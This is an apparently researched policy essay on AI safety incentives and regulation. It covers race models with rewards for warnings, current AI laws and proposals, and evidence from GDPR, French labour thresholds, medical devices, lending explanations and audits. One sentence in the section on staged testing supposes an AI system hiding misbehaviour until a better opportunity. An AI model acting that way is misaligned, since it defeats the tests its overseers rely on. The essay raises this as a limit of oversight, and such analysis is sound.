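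A reward for warnings leads labs of both kinds to issue more of them, including advanced labs that would otherwise have kept quiet. If rivals did not react, warnings would become a stronger sign of progress. Rivals therefore respond to warnings by speeding up more often, which keeps some advanced labs silent. Rewards in the table are on a scale where an accident would be a loss of 25 for the lab.

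| Reward for a warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after it | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

The changes in risk are small because few projects produce a warning. The best reward is about 1.7, and with a reward above 4.2, public warnings do more harm than good. If the lab would lose enough from an accident, the best reward is zero.

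An official might not notice that the reward had become too large. As it rises from 1.7 to 3.25, only the rival's behaviour changes. The share of warnings that come from advanced labs stays at 60 percent, and the warnings remain just as accurate.

Accident risk falls much more when labs can also warn defenders confidentially. Suppose confidential warnings earn the same reward of 3.25 but reduce accident risk by only 2 points, because fewer defenders receive them. The rival's chance of speeding up after a public warning would then fall from 61 to 8 percent, and the overall reduction in risk would grow more than sixfold, from 0.024 to 0.159 points. A government that wants to pay for warnings should therefore pay for confidential ones too.

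### When a faster race is itself dangerous

The models disagree about rewards partly because they make different assumptions about harm and speed.

| Model | Who bears the harm | What the incentive changes | Is speed good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, including the follow-up | The developer that took the risk | Developers' speed | Yes, if the risk is low |
| Bova and colleagues | The developer that took the risk, plus others in two extensions | Inspectors' income and the speed of developers they catch | Yes, if the risk is low |
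| Jensen and colleagues | All developers | The price of computing | Only as a way to win |
| Tsoy | Businesses that use the AI | The cost of errors or of safety training | Wider adoption is good, and research speed plays no part |
| Ding | The lab and its rival | The lab's gain from giving a warning | No, faster research raises accident risk |

If speed is dangerous, the case for rewarding developers with speed is the first to fail. Two developers that help each other move at a speed of 2.5 would both play safe, but they would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with less time for safety research. Even rewards that improve safety methods lose some of their effect, because the labs in Gan's model respond by racing harder.

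Harm to outsiders also weakens the objection that penalties suppress useful risk-taking. Bova and colleagues give an illustration in which unsafe developers move four times as fast and have a 50 percent chance of disaster. Regulation would mostly be over-regulation in this case, because two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones until the risk exceeds 75 percent. But that calculation ignores everyone else. If a disaster costs outsiders k times the value of the prize, unsafe play is better for society only if

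p < (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k).

If outsiders lose as much as the prize is worth, the limit in this illustration falls from 75 to 37.5 percent, so a 50 percent risk is no longer acceptable. If s is 1.5 and outsiders lose nine times the value of the prize, the limit is about 3 percent. Bova and colleagues also find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern when the harm to outsiders is large enough.

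Their advice on paying inspectors still holds, because good inspectors who are paid by bounty run out of offenders to catch. Jensen and colleagues' warning about small subsidies also holds, since their model already includes a disaster that hits every developer. So does Ding's limit on rewards, which exists because a faster rival is dangerous.

Agreements between developers may become more attractive if a catastrophe would hit all of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes one possible arrangement between two firms, in which the leader pauses once it gets too far ahead of safety research, until the research or its rival catches up. According to Gan, this pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities.

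### Assumed numbers

The researchers chose the numbers in these models rather than estimating them from the behaviour of AI developers, and the choice can matter a great deal. In much of their analysis, Han and colleagues set the unsafe speed, s, at 1.5, so safe development takes 50 percent longer. If safety work instead added six weeks to a one-year project, s would be about 1.12. Unsafe development would then be better for society only at risks below about 10 percent, even without counting outsiders, and the conflict zone would run from about 10 to about 70 percent.

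The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is a rough test of the model, because it used the same unsafe speed and three risk levels that fall in different regions of the model. The model predicts far less unsafe play at the highest risk level than at the middle one, but the volunteers' choices did not show this drop. Their races were much shorter than the model's, so its thresholds may not apply exactly. If developers behave like the volunteers, they will need incentives to play safe even at risk levels where the model predicts that safety would spread without them.

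## Do legal requirements for safety work and explanations slow innovation?

Legal requirements have reduced innovation in some industries and mainly changed its direction in others. We have little direct evidence on AI because the main laws are new or haven't taken effect, so most of the evidence below comes from data protection, French labour law and medical devices. Much depends on what a law requires, since needing approval to release a model makes customers wait for it, while engineers can keep working when their company has to report an accident.

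### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Reporting | Testing | Explaining decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Serious incidents, for the most powerful models | The most powerful models | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main rules from December 2027 | Serious incidents | Every system, before sale | Yes |
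| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical incidents and risk assessments | As the developer's own plan provides | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incidents, within 72 hours | As the developer's own plan provides | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None to the public | An external auditor | No |

The EU's high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of the rules for this category were due to take effect in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will take effect on December 2, 2027, except for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, where the date is August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay is that the bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published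 one standard by October 2026.

Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks welcomed the delay, though they still had to tell customers about their chatbots from August 2026. Raposo, writing for Verfassungsblog, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the EU gave itself more time but kept the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

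California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little in its plan. New York's act takes much the same approach.

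*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies in the White House Accord have now accepted. By December 31, 2026, each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways". The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

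Congress is considering three stronger proposals, but none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would leave testing to independent organisations.

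The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses an immediate danger. Apart from the emergency powers, most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

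Requiring tests before internal use slows development much more than requiring them before release. A review before release delays customers' access, but the developer can keep using the model to build the next one. A review before internal use delays that work too, like the waiting periods that Gould and Bostock studied.

### A third of the research budget

None of these rules requires a developer to spend a set amount on safety research. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known proposal for a minimum. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, and estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

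They did not draft a law, but one requiring companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety would be a large change. For OpenAI in 2025, a third would be about $6.4 billion, five and a half times what it would spend on safety at a 6 percent share.

A developer could comply by increasing its research budget or by shifting money to safety from other research. Suppose it spends $100 million on research, including $6 million on safety. To keep its other research at $94 million, it would have to raise its total budget by 41 percent and spend $47 million, a third of the new total, on safety. If the total stayed at $100 million, its other research would shrink by 29 percent. If computing power for capability research also fell by 29 percent, an 18-month race would take about 20 months under Gan's arrival formula.

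Suddenly imposing a legal minimum for safety work, like a large subsidy, would probably raise researchers' pay and lead labs to relabel other work as safety research. In Gan's model, labs required to devote a share of their resources to safety also race harder with the rest. Raising the minimum over several years would give the safety field time to grow, but it would do little about a danger expected within two or three years.

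### What data protection did to start-ups

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies can do with personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Of the laws economists have studied closely, it is probably the most similar to the AI Act.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps left the store because of GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so having fewer new apps also means losing some future successes. Using a model of the market, they estimate that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run.

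The estimate is weak in part because the law reached nearly every app at once, which left no similar unaffected apps for comparison, and Google was changing its requirements for developers in the same year. Some of the apps that left may also have made their money from the data collection the law was supposed to stop. The drop was so large that I doubt these problems explain all of it.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to the American figures, the weekly number of EU deals fell by 17.6 percent and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent. The study covers only the first few months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce it. Any money that moved from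 Europe to America would also make the relative decline larger than the worldwide loss.

Both studies are about young companies, so they are weak evidence about a frontier developer with billions of dollars and a large legal department. They are better evidence about the effects of the EU's high-risk rules, which will apply to small firms selling software for hiring or lending.

### French firms with 49 employees

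In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must follow extra labour rules. It has to set up a works council with a budget, share profits with staff and use stricter procedures for layoffs. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. An invention usually makes a company grow, so a company with 49 employees has a reason not to invent.

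They found that the share of firms with patents dropped sharply just below 50 employees. They also found that when foreign demand for firms' products rose, most firms innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. From these patterns they estimated that the rules cut total French innovation by a little over 5 percent.

In the 2021 working paper, the loss was limited to minor improvements. Companies near the threshold still had reason to try for a breakthrough, because it would make them so much bigger that the extra rules would hardly matter.

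AI laws also use thresholds. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a large developer as one with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It required large developers to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. If the audit cost $2 million, it would add 0.2 percent to the $1 billion. A works council is a much bigger burden for a manufacturer with 50 staff. I therefore think thresholds this high would discourage little innovation, though developers might keep some models just below 10²⁶ calculations to avoid the paperwork.

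### Rules that changed what companies invent

Harvard economist Michael Porter and Claes van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that strict environmental rules can make companies more innovative. For example, a company that has to stop dumping a chemical may discover that it was wasting an expensive material. The weak version of this argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that regulation leads to more innovation that helps companies comply. The strong version is that these innovations save companies more than the regulation costs them.

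The weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental regulation prompts innovation, has done fairly well in tests. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) found that American industries did more research after their compliance costs rose, although they did not obtain more patents. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie and colleagues, 2011) surveyed about 4,200 factories in seven countries and found that stricter policies went with more environmental research. That research improved business performance, but not by enough to make up for the cost of the policies, which is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis.

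The most encouraging result comes from the EU's carbon market, which makes factories and power stations pay for their emissions. Only installations above a certain size have to take part, so *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) could compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. It estimates that the market raised regulated companies' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent, with no fall in their other patents.

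If AI safety rules worked like the carbon market, they would produce more safety research without reducing other research. But companies in that market could hire more engineers, whereas frontier AI developers compete for scarce chips and researchers. The carbon market also charges for each tonne of carbon dioxide, which everyone can measure and which is the same whoever emits it, while AI danger has no equivalent unit.

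### Lighter rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices usually need clinical evidence and formal approval. Makers of medium-risk devices generally only have to show that their device is similar to one already on sale, and most of the lowest-risk devices need no review. The agency occasionally moves a type of device to a lower class.

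*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2022) compared types of medical device that moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that did not. After a move, companies produced more new devices and better patents, especially small and inexperienced companies. More companies entered the market, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell. These results support the view that approval requirements slow innovation, and they come from actual rule changes with comparison groups.

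Surprisingly, Rogers found no measurable increase in serious injuries and deaths from defective devices, and for some types of device the rate of harm fell. The likely reason is lawsuits. Federal approval protects the makers of the riskiest devices from many claims in state courts, so a company that no longer needs approval can lose that protection, which gives it a financial reason to be more careful.

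Rogers's result is not a good reason to rely on lawsuits for frontier AI. The agency chose which devices to move, presumably ones that years of use had shown to be fairly safe, and no frontier model has been in use that long. A patient hurt by a faulty implant can sue a company that is able to pay, but the worst AI accidents could cost more than the developer owns. The result is more relevant to narrow AI systems with a known record.

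*Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) reports that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the agency waited 34 percent longer for approval than later companies, about seven extra months. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval was much faster once the agency had published clear guidelines for that type of device. By this logic, the EU's missing standards could delay companies more than the strictness of its rules, and finishing the standards would speed up innovation without lowering safety.

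### Reasons for a refused loan

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender must normally notify an applicant within 30 days and either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be more specific than "your score was too low", such as "you have missed payments on existing loans". According to the official guidance, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

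In these notices, the lender must explain why it refused, but it doesn't have to explain what would change the decision. The model doesn't have to be transparent either. A lender can use a neural network as long as the lender can work out which factors counted most against the applicant.

European law has two rights to an explanation. One, under the GDPR, lets people subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what this meant, until the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an understandable account of how the procedure had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the company wanted to protect a trade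 secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh that against her right.

The AI Act's right to an explanation is broader in one way, since it also covers decisions that a person makes with help from a high-risk system. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In practice, this right depends on the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed.

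There are signs that these legal requirements changed which models lenders use, though there appears to be no study with a proper comparison group. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a neural network for credit scoring, adapting a complex model to the law instead of giving it up. Each factor could push a score in only one direction, so an extra missed payment, for example, could never improve an applicant's score. This constraint made it possible to produce the legally required reasons.

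American lending law could help test whether requiring explanations slows innovation, though nobody seems to have used it this way. Lenders that refuse credit to consumers or very small businesses must give them reasons or tell them how to request those reasons, but a business with more than $1 million in revenue generally gets written reasons only if it asks. If the duty deters lenders from using complex models, they should have adopted such models sooner for larger businesses. The comparison would need to account for other differences between the loans, including that loans to larger businesses often involve a human loan officer.

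There is better evidence that explanation duties stimulated research. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* in direct response to the GDPR. They proposed telling people the smallest change that would have led to a different result, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned €4,000 more". The method works with any model because the software only has to try different inputs and check the outputs. Many researchers have since built on the idea. In the 2025 case, the court said an explanation of this kind might be sufficient.

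Requiring simple models would be a much more burdensome rule. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) cites work by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess showing that limiting companies to simple, fully transparent algorithms is wasteful if the company and the regulator want roughly the same thing and complex models perform much better. Rudin's evidence suggests that complex models often don't perform much better at credit scoring, so the loss there may be small.

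### Test on a few people, then decide

Guerreiro and colleagues also propose a rule for approving AI systems. In the first stage, the regulator either allows release or requires a limited test and sets the number of users. In the second, it uses the test results to decide whether to allow full release or withdraw the system.

They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers and the public disagree about the danger. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from a new system. The public thinks the system has a 20 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $200 million and the developer should not release it. The developer thinks the chance is only 2 percent. If it has to pay for any harm afterwards, it expects to pay $20 million, so it releases the system. A bigger tax would fix this only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, which it cannot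 observe.

The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. That can produce the right decision about full release, but it may lead to too much testing first, probably because an optimistic developer expects test results to lower the charge.

The size of the test matters because a test puts its own users, and others, at some risk. In the model, the chance of learning anything from n users is

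(n/κ)^α,

as long as n is below κ, the number at which a test is sure to work. The value of α, which is at most 1, describes how quickly small tests become informative. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test with 100 users has a 10 percent chance of working and one with 2,500 users has a 50 percent chance. Going from 100 users to 2,500 multiplies the number of people exposed by 25 but the chance of learning something by only five. If α is close to zero, even a tiny test is nearly certain to work, and the regulator can require one at very little cost to innovation.

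Developers in the model sometimes choose to test even when no rule requires it, because they also want to find out early if a product is bad. In those cases the requirement burdens them less than it appears to. Guerreiro and colleagues point to similar existing rules for financial products and self-driving cars, where regulators allowed pilot schemes in limited areas before deciding on wider use.

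The rule gives the best possible outcome in the model, but the model's assumptions fit some AI systems much better than others. The model treats the public's beliefs as correct. It has a single developer, so waiting never means falling behind a competitor. It also assumes that the regulator can undo an early release, which is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and runs on the company's own computers, but wrong for an AI system that anyone can download. A test with 2,500 users would also reveal little about whether a system is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

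Approval also requires staff. Third Way, an American think tank, supports compulsory testing before release but says the $15 million budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is too small for it to assess models systematically. Suppose a regulator has three teams that each take a month to review a model. It can review 36 models a year. If developers submit 60 a year, the queue will grow by 24 annually, which would delay releases without making anyone safer.

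Understaffing slowed American drug approval until 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) found that approvals then became faster, with no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn. Frontier AI developers could easily afford similar fees, although a regulator that depends on fees may become too friendly with the companies paying them.

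The political obstacles to approval may be greater than the economic ones. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary review of new models. According to Fortune (2026), he had cancelled the signing of an earlier version because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, and companies might have found a longer review too burdensome.

### Who gains from a common rule

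A careful company has reason to want a law that holds its rivals to the same standard. Suppose a thorough safety audit costs $5 million and a superficial one costs $500,000. If both lead to the same certificate and customers can't tell the audits apart, the company that chooses the thorough one pays $4.5 million more for no advantage in the market. A legal standard for audits removes that disadvantage. An auditor made this argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that rules would also keep careful auditors from being undercut. His reasoning is sound, though he would profit from such rules.

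ARI (2026), the group behind the 25 percent tax credit, wrote to the Senate in September with other advocacy organisations. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and called for compulsory independent audits and government safety standards.

An experiment in India shows that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect how truthfully they report. Factories in Gujarat were required to have pollution audits, but they chose and paid the auditors, who often reported that a dirty factory was clean. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced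 their pollution.

Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The government could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. This would improve on the Accord without making audits longer, so it would hardly slow developers.

The main argument against common rules is that they favour big companies, because many compliance costs don't depend on company size. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. The upper figure is about 20 percent of the revenue from a system that earns €200,000, but about 0.2 percent for one that earns €20 million.

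The GDPR led websites to use fewer outside companies for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) reports that this use fell by 15 percent in the week after the law took effect. Websites mostly dropped the smaller companies, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. The number of outside companies per website recovered by the end of 2018, so at least some of the decline was temporary.

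Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as California did. The sponsors of the first FRONTIER Act similarly defended it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying that focusing on a handful of companies protects innovation. Such exemptions work while only rich companies can build dangerous models. As training gets cheaper, a small developer could reach the same capabilities with almost no legal duties.

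### Forecasts and first measurements

Forecasts of the AI Act's cost have differed widely. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. The prediction relied on a study for the European Commission that estimated the extra cost at up to 17 percent of the investment in a system. CEPS, a Brussels institute that had worked on that study, objected that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, and only if their makers were not already doing any of the required work.

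The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk. If 10 percent do, and all of them face the full 17 percent, the average cost is 1.7 percent of AI investment. That is a more believable figure for paperwork and testing, but it leaves out lost sales and products that companies never start. The fall in new apps after the GDPR was far larger than I would expect from paperwork costs alone, so I wouldn't treat 1.7 percent as an upper limit.

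Nobody can check either forecast yet, because the high-risk rules haven't started. No study appears to have measured how SB 53 has affected investment or new companies. Leading developers have released several new models since the law took effect, including GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't prevent releases. It may have delayed them slightly, but publishing a safety plan probably doesn't take long.

Older laws have already delayed AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Italy's regulator had ChatGPT blocked for most of April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working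 days of the block, then returned to normal as people found ways around it. This short-lived effect on adoption came from a ban, not from a requirement for safety work or explanations.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for bias by race and sex. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so many of the others may have concluded that it didn't. A rule that leads to so few audits will hardly slow innovation or produce much safety work.

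The studies of older industries are therefore a fair guide to how legal requirements affect small firms and the use of AI in lending, hiring and medicine, but a very poor guide to how they affect the pace of frontier research. No app maker or device company was using its latest product to build the next one, and few faced a handful of rivals only months behind. There are only models of how rules would affect that race, and in those models the rules that matter most are limits on computing power and on internal use, neither of which is in any law now in force.
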